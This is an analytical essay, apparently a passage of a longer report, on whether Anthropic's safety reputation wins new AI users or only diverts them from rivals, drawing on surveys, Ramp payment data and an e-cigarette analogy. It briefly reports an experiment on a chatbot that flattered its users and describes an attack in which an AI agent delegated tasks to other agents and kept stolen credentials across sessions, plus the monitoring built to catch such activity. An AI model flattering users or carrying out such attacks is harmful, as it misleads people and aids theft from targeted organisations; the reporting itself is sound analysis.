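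Morning Consult, a polling company, asked business and IT decision-makers which of 18 needs they associate with each of eight AI brands. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink gives a brand a positive score on a need if buyers link the two more than the brand's general prominence would predict. Anthropic scored +6 among IT decision-makers for "governed innovation" and +6 among business decision-makers for "audit-ready governance". Google and OpenAI scored between −4 and −6 on governance. On "trustworthy AI", which Pink ranks as the most important need in the market, Anthropic scored only +1 among IT decision-makers and −1 among business decision-makers. It scored −5 and −7 on measurable value.

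So these buyers see Anthropic as the company that will get them through an audit, but not as notably more trustworthy than its rivals. That fits the expectation that buyers reward the kinds of safety that protect them. However, the survey measures associations, not purchases. People who had used Anthropic's products linked them with more needs than other respondents did, so favourable impressions may follow from use as well as lead to it. About half of the respondents had never used Anthropic, and its recent use was the lowest of the eight brands. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that by April 2026, data from the corporate-card company Ramp put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers, so the survey and the spending data describe different buyers or different dates.

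Ramp can see what companies pay for, which makes its evidence harder to dismiss than a survey. In March 2026 its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, looked at businesses buying AI services for the first time. According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Anthropic won about 70 per cent of its contests with OpenAI for these customers, a reversal of the 2025 pattern, even though it charged more. Kharazian judges Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, roughly equal to OpenAI's Codex, which is cheaper and arguably better on certain benchmarks. Anthropic was also forgoing revenue because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

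Customers who pay more for a similar product must be paying for something the comparison leaves out, which could be a safety reputation. Kharazian suggests other explanations. Anthropic was popular early on with engineers and enthusiasts, the people whom colleagues ask about AI, and may now be benefiting from their recommendations. They would then be what Rogers calls opinion leaders. This would weaken the safety explanation, because engineers who try a coding tool can see for themselves whether it works and are among the buyers who least need a trusted name. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to a sales strategy, its early focus on enterprise customers.

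Kharazian also suggests, half seriously, that Anthropic has become cool. He points to the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, who both said they had started using Claude after the backlash over OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense. Fashion and reputation are hard to separate here, since Claude was fashionable partly because people approved of Anthropic's position on surveillance and weapons. That position has little bearing on whether Claude is safe to connect to a payroll system.

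Performance is a stronger rival explanation than Kharazian's comparison implies, because benchmarks may not measure what programmers like about a tool. The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test, because Anthropic's reputation for safety was much the same as before, but Mowshowitz says its models were weaker in practical use for a time compared with its rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz considers that weak by the company's own standards and says it struggled relative to OpenAI. If customers had been buying mainly on reputation, the quality of a few releases should have mattered less. The test is imperfect, since he also mentions a dispute over data storage and claims that demand is seasonal.

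Price matters too. Axios quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of the food-waste company Mill, who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thinks some freely available models are as good as more expensive ones. If he is right, the willingness to pay more that Ramp observed in March may not last.

### Experiments with labels and warnings

An experiment that offered people identical AI products from developers with different safety reputations could settle whether reputation affects what they buy. Researchers have mostly varied labels instead, and have often measured opinions rather than purchases.

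Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used one of those two words. They then asked them to judge what the car should do in three scenarios and fill in a questionnaire about accepting the technology. People who read the "trustworthy" version judged the scenarios no differently from those who read the "reliable" version, but they rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

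Studies of health care come closer to measuring demand, because they ask people to trade one feature for another. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested labels for an AI device in cardiology. Patients were most willing to use the device if the label mentioned clinician oversight, regulatory approval, high performance and a clear benefit from the AI. Expert endorsement and details of data privacy mattered less. Patients may have given so much weight to the regulator and the clinician because neither has much to gain from selling the device.

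Studies of what people would pay for health AI give a similar ranking. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review, found seven studies that estimated the value of individual features in dollars per month or per visit. People would pay most for performance and usability, including up to $79 for less uncertainty in a decision. They would pay least, between 2 cents and $2, for the format of results and for ethical concerns. The amounts come from different products and aren't strictly comparable, and ethical concerns are broader than safety. Still, the findings suggest that a developer may struggle to charge patients extra for its principles.

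Research on warnings covers the opposite case, in which people hear something bad about an AI system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with AI, a warning about flattery, or a warning that also described the effects of flattery. Both warnings made people think the chatbot was less objective. The more detailed one also lowered their opinion of its answers, but by only 0.14 standard deviations, slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. None of the labels did much to stop the chatbot's advice from swaying people.

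None of these experiments varied a named developer's record while keeping the product the same. von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, used a design that would suit such a test. They asked German radiologists to choose between hypothetical AI tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price, or to choose none. If the design included two developers that differed only in their reputation for safety, it would show how many buyers switched supplier and how many bought a tool when they would otherwise have bought none.

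The second premise is probably true of the choice of supplier, though the effect seems modest. Enterprise buyers associate Anthropic with good governance, some name safety as a reason for choosing it, and its early success at higher prices is consistent with buyers paying more for its reputation. The experiments suggest that people care more about performance and outside assurance than about a developer's principles, and Anthropic's difficult period suggests that customers notice when a rival's model is better. A reputation for safety seems likely to decide the choice when two products are similar and the buyer answers to a regulator.

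### Whether talk of danger puts buyers off

A developer that builds its reputation on safety has to keep reminding people that AI is dangerous. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that this backfires with the general public. By the 1930s, she writes, airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie and killed 270 people, and the industry permanently gave up the word "safe".

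Gioino sees the same mistake in an Anthropic television advertisement that opened with a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks viewers came away believing that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopia. She also cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good.

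Her case is an analogy supported by polls about AI in general, none of which compares people who have heard Anthropic's warnings with people who have not. Dario Amodei rejects her diagnosis and blames the public's mood on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases. Gioino concedes that the warnings have worked on engineers, investors and enterprise buyers, who take them as a sign of diligence. Enterprises are Anthropic's main customers, so the company may lose little if the warnings frighten other people.

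If she is right about the public, though, a safety reputation could win customers for a developer while slowing the spread of the technology. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic's warnings cut the number of people who will ever use AI from 100 to 95, and that the reputation they create raises its share of those users from 30 to 40 per cent. Anthropic would then have 38 customers instead of 30, even though fewer people used AI.

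### Safety monitoring that kept some customers away

In 2026 some of Anthropic's customers had to choose between two kinds of safety. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, it began storing customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the worst misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, each harmless on its own. A system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such operation, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

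Many customers in regulated industries could not easily accept this. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its clients, amend contracts and arrange audits, and rules on privileged or confidential material can restrict who may look at it. According to Anthropic, customers generally understood the reason for the policy but found it difficult to use the models it covered. Mowshowitz lists the storage policy among the causes of the company's weaker third quarter.

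*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after pushback from enterprises, a month after OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the records in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search a moving window of recent activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. When they find something, they send the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or responses, and no Anthropic employee reads the underlying conversations. More than 100 customers helped with the design, and a public beta began in November.

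The outcome looks good for both sides, but Anthropic accommodated its customers before the replacement was ready. When protection against large-scale misuse conflicted with protection of customers' data, the customers wanted their data protected. From September, eligible customers could use Fable without any storage while they waited. The older checks for such customers examined requests one at a time, so for some months Anthropic had presumably lost the ability to detect misuse across multiple requests, which was why it had stored data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers using models of this class, so two customers of the same trusted brand can have quite different terms.

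### Whether to use AI at all

Ramp's finding about first-time buyers does not show that Anthropic's reputation brings in new users, because all of those businesses had already decided to buy AI from somebody. Anthropic would have won 70 per cent of them whether its reputation had created half of the demand or none of it. The effect on adoption depends on how many businesses would have bought no AI if Anthropic had not existed, which a count of contests between suppliers does not measure.

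Surveys of the public link trust in AI to confidence in the people responsible for it. In 2025 KPMG and the University of Melbourne published a model of trust in AI based on online surveys of about 1,000 people per country. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports the model's coefficients, which estimate how strongly trust varies with each factor when the others stay the same. Confidence in the governance of AI had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.62, followed by expected benefits at 0.23 and knowledge and training at 0.11. Worry about risks had only a weak negative one, at −0.08.

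Confidence in governance here includes confidence in the organisations that develop AI and a belief that the laws are adequate. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that a well-regarded developer makes people more comfortable with AI. It also suggests that reassuring people about governance does more than trying to talk them out of their fears, and that Gioino's frightened viewers may not lose much trust. But the model describes the public's confidence in developers and regulators as a whole, so it cannot show that one company's good reputation raises trust. People may also think well of the institutions around AI because they already like AI.

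Nor does more trust in AI always mean more use. In 2025, 48.4 per cent of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, against 17.8 per cent of Romanians, the highest and lowest shares in the European Union. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 in Denmark. Lucau and colleagues think that digital skills and opportunities to use AI for work or study explain the gap in use better than trust does. A comparison of two countries can't establish that, and KPMG's own panels, which over-represented educated city-dwellers in Romania, found slightly more regular use of AI there than in Denmark. But changes within Denmark also suggest that many people use AI without especially trusting it. Private use of generative AI rose from 33 to 62 per cent between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of trust in AI was still a middling 0.41 at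 the end of that period.

They can do so because the stakes are low. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), a study of privacy and personalised AI, includes a simple model of who needs reassurance. A person earns 20 without the AI service and 35 with it, minus any loss of money or privacy they expect. Someone who expects to lose 6 uses the service anyway, since 29 is more than 20. Someone who expects to lose 18 stays away, since 17 is less than 20. A label that removed the risk entirely would be worth 6 to the first person, who already uses the service, and 15 to the second, who would start using it.

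A reputation for safety lowers the expected loss without removing it. If a trusted developer cut everyone's expected loss by a third, the person who had feared losing 18 would now fear losing 12 and would adopt. Someone who had feared losing 30 would still expect to lose 20 and would stay away. The existing user would feel safer and might change supplier. A reputation therefore creates new use only among people who were already fairly close to adopting, and their number will vary with the task. There may be almost none among people who want help with an email, but there could be many among banks considering agents in their core systems.

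The testimonials for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offer the most direct evidence that such buyers exist. One firm with clients in regulated fields told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI "in parts of the business that we wouldn't have been able to before". Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Pogorelec's publication that the arrangement was "critical to broader adoption of advanced AI in security-sensitive organizations". Anthropic chose which customers to quote in its announcement, and they described plans more than results. But both statements are about AI use that would not otherwise have happened.

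They also suggest that reputation was not enough. These customers already knew Anthropic as the careful developer, and some had worked with it for months, yet they kept its best models out of sensitive work until they could hold the data themselves. A reputation for safety may have helped persuade them to spend time on the design, but whether they adopted it depended on a technical arrangement that their own staff could inspect. OpenAI had announced its answer to the same problem a month earlier.

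## New use or a change of supplier

The third premise of the argument is that some of the AI use a safety reputation brings is new. The companies that told Anthropic its safeguards would let them use AI in new parts of the business were describing new use, or market expansion. A company that switches from ChatGPT to Claude was already using AI and has only changed supplier. Anthropic's sales figures can't show whether the premise is true, because both kinds of customer add to them equally.

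Economists who assess mergers want to know where a product's customers would go if it disappeared, and they call the fraction who would move to a particular rival the diversion ratio. A similar measure, the diversion share d, is the fraction of a trusted developer's added customers who would otherwise have used a rival's system. If a reputation for safety brings in G customers, (1 − d)G of them are new to AI. For a gain of 1,000 customers, that is 100 new users when d is 0.9 and 800 when d is 0.2.

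### One hundred imagined firms

Suppose that, of 100 firms in a market, 40 pay a rival for AI, 10 pay the trusted developer and 50 pay nobody. A year later, the trusted developer has 30 customers. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| | Firms paying the trusted developer | Firms paying the rival | Firms paying for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 firms leave the rival | 30 | 20 | 50 |
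| 20 firms keep the rival and add the trusted developer | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 firms buy AI for the first time | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The trusted developer's customers triple in all three cases. Its share of all subscriptions rises from 20 per cent to 60 per cent if firms leave the rival, and to 43 per cent in the other two cases. Market share therefore rises most in a case where no new firms have started using AI. Both companies' customer numbers are the same in the last two cases, so distinguishing them requires also knowing how many firms pay for any AI.

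If the trusted developer signed 20 first-time buyers, some of them might have adopted AI without it. If 15 had been about to sign with the rival that year, d is 0.75 and the expansion is five firms.

Customers are a poor unit of measurement when they pay for several competing systems at once, a practice economists call multihoming. For example, a bank might use a rival's chatbot to write 1,000 summaries a month, then buy the trusted developer's agent to rank 200 money-laundering cases while keeping the chatbot. The bank would count as a diverted customer because it would have used a rival's AI anyway, but all 200 cases would be new use, of the kind that worries critics. A developer's d could therefore be close to 1 when measured by customers and close to 0 when measured by tasks.

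### Early use and permanent use

The value of d also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a trusted supplier persuades 35 hospitals to adopt AI agents. Without that supplier, 30 of them would have bought agents from a rival two years later, and five would never have adopted them. After one year, all 35 count as market expansion. After three years, only five do, and the other 30 count as diversion because they would by then have been using a rival's agents.

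The 30 early starters add 60 hospital-years of extra use, which the five permanent additions would take 12 years to match. The early starters matter more if the main danger is that regulators run out of time, but the permanent additions may matter more in the end if the main danger is a lasting loss of skills or jobs.

### What three model releases did to demand

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for signs that a new language model brings new use (expansion) and that it draws use from rival models (diversion). He used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models. The records covered daily use of 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. He compared what happened to rival models when a new one came out.

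After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, its use rose and use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama did not obviously change. Anthropic's customers had mostly upgraded between Anthropic models, which is neither market expansion nor diversion from a rival. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 5 February, was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and use of those models did not fall at the time. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without obviously reducing use of other models, although OpenRouter at first offered only a free version with usage limits. Fradkin interprets both Google releases as expanding the market.

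Of the three releases, the one from the developer best known for safety expanded the market least, which counts slightly against the idea that a careful developer draws in new use. But Google's models in the sample were far cheaper on average, and price would explain the difference at least as well as trust.

However, the records are weak evidence. Use of OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion over the three months. In a market growing that fast, a rival whose use holds steady may have missed out on customers it would otherwise have gained. Fradkin also has to assume that a release did not bring people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A programmer who moved there after using Gemini directly through Google would look like new demand. And most of the activity came from programming tools and apps for chatting with invented characters, whose users are very different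 from a bank's risk committee.

Fradkin found that apps commonly used more than one model. Two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second and several other models had substantial use. Two chat apps also mixed models. An app serves many people, so each person might still have used only one model. But Claude kept its customers at $3 per million tokens, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark, with 72.9 per cent to Claude's 60.4. Fradkin mentions branding as one possible reason, along with qualities that benchmarks miss and better integration with coding tools.

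### Companies that pay for both

Ramp's payment records cover a broader set of firms. *Anthropic's breakout month*, which Ramp published in February 2026, reports that 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were each losing around 4 per cent of their customers a month. Kharazian concluded that most of Anthropic's new customers already paid OpenAI and were adding a second supplier, and that businesses were not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic.

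The overlap in customers supports Kharazian better than the cancellations do. A loss of 4 per cent a month compounds to 39 per cent in a year, so many firms could have switched. OpenAI also had about twice as many customers as Anthropic, so the same rate meant about twice as many departures. In January, OpenAI would have lost roughly 1.5 per cent of all firms, while Anthropic signed up roughly 3.5 per cent (a net gain of 2.8 points, plus replacements for the customers it lost). If every firm that left OpenAI had gone straight to Anthropic, they would have made up about two-fifths of its new customers. Switching was therefore probably the smaller part of Anthropic's growth that month, but it could still have been significant. Firms may also try a second supplier for some months before dropping the first, and Kharazian acknowledges that the overlap could shrink as they settle on one.

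In May 2026, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* reported that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had "switched from another GenAI vendor". This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the figures measure different things. The 79 per cent is the share of customers with two suppliers at one moment, the 4 per cent is the share who cancel in a month, and the 43 per cent concerns customers' history. If "switched" covers any firm that had bought from another vendor before it came to Anthropic, a firm that kept paying OpenAI could be counted in both the 79 and the 43 per cent. *The Great AI Switching*, an independent dashboard built on Ramp's data, uses a definition of this kind and puts the share of Anthropic's customers who had used another provider first at 34 per cent in early 2026, down from 78 per cent two years earlier.

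A stricter reading, in which 43 per cent had dropped their old supplier, fits poorly with another figure in the same May article. Of the firms that paid either Anthropic or OpenAI, 52 per cent paid both. Combined with the two companies' shares in April, this implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI, so no more than a third could have left it. Some might have left a smaller vendor instead, but few firms in the sample paid one.

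The looser reading also has a problem, because if nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's customers paid OpenAI in January and most had done so first, the share with an earlier supplier should have been well above 43 per cent. Ramp's separate vendor profile of Anthropic, which uses procurement records, gives a "competitor switch rate" of 67 per cent for April. Ramp does not define that rate or the 43 per cent. It also reports that 8 per cent of businesses paid both companies in early 2025, although by its own count only 4 per cent paid Anthropic at all. The figures are best taken as showing that many of Anthropic's customers had used a rival first and that most of those customers kept the rival. None of the figures is an estimate of d, because a firm already using ChatGPT may have bought Claude for work it had never given to any AI.

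### A ceiling on new adopters

The share of firms paying for any AI gives a better idea of how many of Anthropic's added customers could have been new to AI. According to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 14.3 per cent of firms paid Anthropic in October 2025 and 44.8 per cent paid for any AI. Ramp's figures for February 2026 were 24.4 and 47.6 per cent. Anthropic's share had risen by 10.1 percentage points and the total by 2.8.

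If no firm gave up AI in those four months, newcomers could account for at most 2.8 points of Anthropic's gain, or 28 per cent of it. The rest must have come from firms that already paid for AI. If some firms did give up AI, newcomers could account for more, since they could have replaced those firms without changing the total. For instance, if 1 per cent of all firms stopped paying, the maximum would be 3.8 points, or 38 per cent. The proportions were much the same over a longer period. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* puts Anthropic at 34.4 per cent in April and the total at 50.6, gains of 20.1 and 5.8 points since October.

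If the number of firms paying for AI would not have fallen without Anthropic, then by February Anthropic had raised it by at most 2.8 per cent of the sample. That limit includes any firms that bought from OpenAI because they were copying Anthropic's customers. The real effect was probably smaller, because although Anthropic was winning most first-time buyers by then, many of them would presumably have chosen OpenAI if Claude had not existed. Safety was also only one of Anthropic's attractions.

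The assumption that total adoption would have held steady could be wrong, though. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports that adoption stalled at 45 per cent in November 2025, even as Anthropic gained 0.8 points and Google 0.7. Without those gains, it might have fallen. The article also says that Google's AI was expanding the company's market, since many buyers had never paid for its office software or cloud services. Those buyers were new to Google, but they may already have been using another company's AI.

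The ceiling is also much less restrictive than it was in the spring. Between August and October 2026 the total rose by 1.6 points and Anthropic's share by 1.3, so all of Anthropic's net gain could in principle have come from firms new to AI. The same is true of OpenAI, whose share rose by 1.1 points. When developers all grow slowly together, the totals give little evidence of which developer brought in which firms.

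If a lack of trust were holding many buyers back, adoption should jump in regulated industries once they have a supplier they trust. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives this mixed support. Adoption rose most in finance, by six points in the quarter to March. But it rose by five points in manufacturing and construction, and by only three in health care, where safety might be expected to matter most. The report does not break these gains down by supplier.

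### What Ramp can see

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the latest edition of the index, puts overall adoption in October 2026 at 56.8 per cent of businesses. Adoption was 44.8 per cent for Anthropic, 40.6 per cent for OpenAI and 6.3 per cent for SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. These figures are not directly comparable with the series that ended in the spring, because Ramp changed its method in June to capture more of large companies' spending.

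Ramp's new method puts OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic in April, reversing the finding that Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says that in the first month of the new series Anthropic rose 2.5 points to 41 per cent and OpenAI slipped 0.1 points to 39.5 per cent. The revised April shares were therefore about 38.5 per cent for Anthropic and 39.6 per cent for OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's apparent losses that spring may have been payments that Ramp failed to count. That weakens the case that customers were leaving OpenAI, and it means that more of Anthropic's customers may have been paying both companies than the May figures imply.

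Ramp now draws on the card and bill payments of more than 85,000 American businesses, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. Kharazian wrote that Ramp's customers tend to be larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American firm. Ramp's adoption rate for March 2026 was 50.4 per cent, while the Census Bureau's survey put the share of businesses using AI at 18.9 per cent. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that such estimates have different denominators. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample about the previous two weeks. The consultancy McKinsey, which found regular use at nearly nine in ten organisations, questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

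Ramp probably has few customers that are slow to trust AI. If a safety reputation mainly persuades cautious institutions, Ramp's data would miss much of that reputation's effect.

Payment records also miss free tools, AI features inside other software and the intensity of use, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A firm whose staff had used free chatbots for two years would enter Ramp's data as a new adopter on the day it bought Claude, making expansion look larger than it is. A bank that paid FIS for the financial-crimes agent designed with Anthropic might never appear as an Anthropic customer, which would make expansion look smaller.

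### Heavier use by the same firms

Most of the recent growth in AI use has come from existing adopters using more of it. According to Ramp's spring report, the share of firms paying for AI had nearly doubled since January 2025, while average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold. When prices fall, spending understates the increase in use. Among firms that track their tokens with Ramp, spending rose by 8.9 per cent and the number of tokens by 37.1 per cent in the month to late October 2026.

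This growth is very uneven. By Kharazian's count, 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. These businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm that pays for it. Most are technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture capital behind them, and they seem unlikely to have been waiting for a developer they could trust. Engineering teams also account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and programmers can test code themselves rather than rely on a developer's reputation.

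Use appears to be spreading into other work. Customer service and support rose from 0.8 per cent of that spending in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian suspects that companies are deploying chatbots to deal with customers. That would be new use by firms that Ramp had long counted as adopters, and it would expose customers to AI they did not choose. But he expects such work to go to cheap, fast models, which suggests that price matters more than reputation to the growth of this market.

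A reputation for safety could still influence which tasks a firm gives to AI. The regulated companies that worked with Anthropic on its safeguards already used AI in some departments and wanted it in more sensitive ones. To measure the reputation's effect, a researcher would need to know which tasks each firm gave to AI, when, and what the firm would have done if the supplier known for safety had not been available. Ramp's public data are broken down only by department, not by task.

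### E-cigarettes as a test case

Public-health researchers have argued over a similar problem with e-cigarettes for more than a decade. E-cigarettes heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco, so they expose users to far fewer toxic substances than smoking does. Smokers who switch to them benefit, but people who would otherwise have used neither product take on a new risk.

There is good evidence that some smokers switch to vaping. Hajek, Phillips-Waller and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, randomly assigned 886 people at British stop-smoking services to e-cigarettes or to products such as patches and gum, with counselling for both groups. After a year, 18.0 per cent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, against 9.9 per cent of the other group. Among those who had stopped, 9 per cent in the other group were still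 using their nicotine products, while 80 per cent in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, so most of the latter had switched to a less harmful habit without giving up nicotine.

The trial could not show how many non-smokers e-cigarettes attract, because it recruited only smokers who wanted to stop. Surveys give a partial answer. In 2024 the British charity Action on Smoking and Health estimated that 53 per cent of adults who vaped in Great Britain were former smokers, 39 per cent still smoked and 8 per cent had never smoked. The vapers who still smoked resemble the firms that pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these vapers are giving up cigarettes, and others have added a second source of nicotine.

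Few never-smokers vaped, but their number rose rapidly. *Vaping among adults in England who have never regularly smoked* (Jackson and colleagues, 2024) found that about 0.5 per cent of these adults vaped in the years up to 2020, and 3.5 per cent, or roughly a million people, by April 2024. The rise coincided with the arrival of cheap disposable devices. Expansion can therefore be slight for years and then grow quickly when the product changes, so a value of d measured early in a market may not hold later.

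The new use came sooner among American teenagers. In the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had vaped in the previous 30 days rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019, then fell to 7.8 per cent in 2024. Few of those who vaped can have been doing so to quit smoking, since only 7.6 per cent of high-school students smoked cigarettes in 2017.

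The most heated dispute is over whether vaping leads young people to smoke, which researchers call the gateway effect. *Association Between Initial Use of e-Cigarettes and Subsequent Cigarette Smoking Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (Soneji and colleagues, 2017) combined nine studies that followed 17,389 people over time. Among those who had never smoked at the start, about 30 per cent of those who had tried e-cigarettes later tried smoking, compared with about 8 per cent of the rest. After adjustment for other known risk factors, the odds of trying smoking were still about three and a half times as high for those who had tried e-cigarettes.

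Sceptics reply that teenagers who like risk, or whose friends smoke, are more likely to try both products, and that no questionnaire captures all such differences. They also point to trends in the whole population. *Examining the relationship of vaping to smoking initiation among US youth and young adults* (Levy, Warner and colleagues, 2019) found that youth smoking fell two to four times as fast after vaping took off in about 2014 as it had before. This is hard to reconcile with a large gateway effect and suggests that vaping replaced some smoking. It doesn't prove that, because smoking kept falling after 2019, when vaping was falling too. By 2024 only 1.7 per cent of high-school students smoked. There could still be a small gateway effect, outweighed by a larger decline that has other causes.

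Removing a product shows more directly what its users would do without it. Friedman (2021), in *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales of Flavored Tobacco Products in San Francisco, California*, found that the odds of smoking among the city's high-school students roughly doubled relative to other districts after the ban, which covered flavoured e-cigarettes. This would mean that many young vapers might otherwise have smoked. Critics objected that the city's students had answered the survey before officials began enforcing the ban. A long, unexpected loss of access to Claude would offer a comparable test for AI, if researchers could see which customers switched to another model and which went back to doing the work themselves.

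AI may have a gateway effect of its own, if firms that start with a careful developer go on to use less careful ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looks at businesses that use platforms offering hundreds of models, including cheap Chinese ones. In June 2026, 93.2 per cent of them also paid Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee a month on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical firm that pays for it. Perhaps Claude gave these firms the confidence to try other models. They could equally be firms that try everything, and would have found the other models anyway.

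## Harms that a developer's safety work does not remove

Suppose that a safety reputation does bring in new users, as the regulated firms that wanted AI in more sensitive work suggest it might. The fourth premise is that their use carries harms which the developer's safety work does not remove. That work acts mainly on per-use risk, not on scale risk, which depends on how widely or how fast people use AI. If N customers use a system and each has a per-use risk of h a year, the expected harm in a year is

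N × h + S(N)

where S(N) is the scale risk at that number of users. Safety work lowers h, but if it also attracts new users it raises N, which appears in both parts of the sum.

For example, a developer with 1,000 customers might halve the harm from each customer's use. Total per-use harm falls by half if the number of customers stays the same, and by a quarter if the improvement brings in 500 more who would otherwise have used no AI. If it brings in 1,500 such customers instead, total per-use harm rises by a quarter. Scale risk rises whenever new users arrive, and safety work on the model may do nothing to limit it.

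### Six harms

The table gives the likely direction of each effect, not its size.

| Harm | Do safer models reduce it? | Does wider use increase it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Yes, together with good security | Yes, as more data comes within reach of AI systems |
| Criminal misuse | Yes, on the developer's own systems | Somewhat, by giving criminals more accounts and agents to hijack |
| Job displacement | No, and reliability may increase it | Yes |
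| Dependence on AI | Partly | Yes, especially once the alternatives disappear |
| Many firms relying on one model | They make a shared failure rarer but no smaller | Yes, if firms choose the same model |
| Concentration of power | No | Yes, if a few developers gain most of the use |

Data leaks and criminal misuse are mostly per-use risks. A developer can encrypt records, limit what an agent may open and train a model to refuse to help with stolen passwords, and these measures protect new customers as well as old ones. Wider use still adds some risk, because more hospitals give agents access to their records and criminals have more legitimate accounts to steal. And a refusal prevents a crime only if the criminal can't get the same help from another model.

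Safety work can make job displacement worse by making models more reliable, so that they need less human checking. Novo Nordisk's system compiles a trial report in minutes instead of weeks because it does the job well. Companies would still need people to check a model that often invented results. Displaced workers may find other jobs, and some companies will use AI to do more work with the same staff, but neither outcome depends much on how safe the model is.

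People or institutions are dependent on AI when they can no longer manage without it. A model that flags uncertain answers might slow this by prompting people to think for themselves. But as the model makes fewer mistakes, people get less practice at finding them, and a hospital, for example, has less reason to keep paying people who could do the work without AI.

Suppose 1,000 banks each use a different model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. About ten banks will suffer one in a typical year, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. If all 1,000 use the same model, the average is still ten a year, but the failures happen at every bank at once, in about one year in a hundred. Halving the model's chance of failure makes such a year half as likely but no less severe. If the banks all chose the model because it was safer, the safety work will have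 made its failures less frequent but also caused each one to affect more banks.

Safety work does the least to prevent concentration of power. Every customer adds to a developer's revenue, and a trusted company will more easily become established in hospitals and governments. Anthropic's public-benefit status and its Long-Term Benefit Trust affect who would control the company's power and for what purpose, but not how much it has. But if many suppliers share the market, wider adoption may not give any of them much power.

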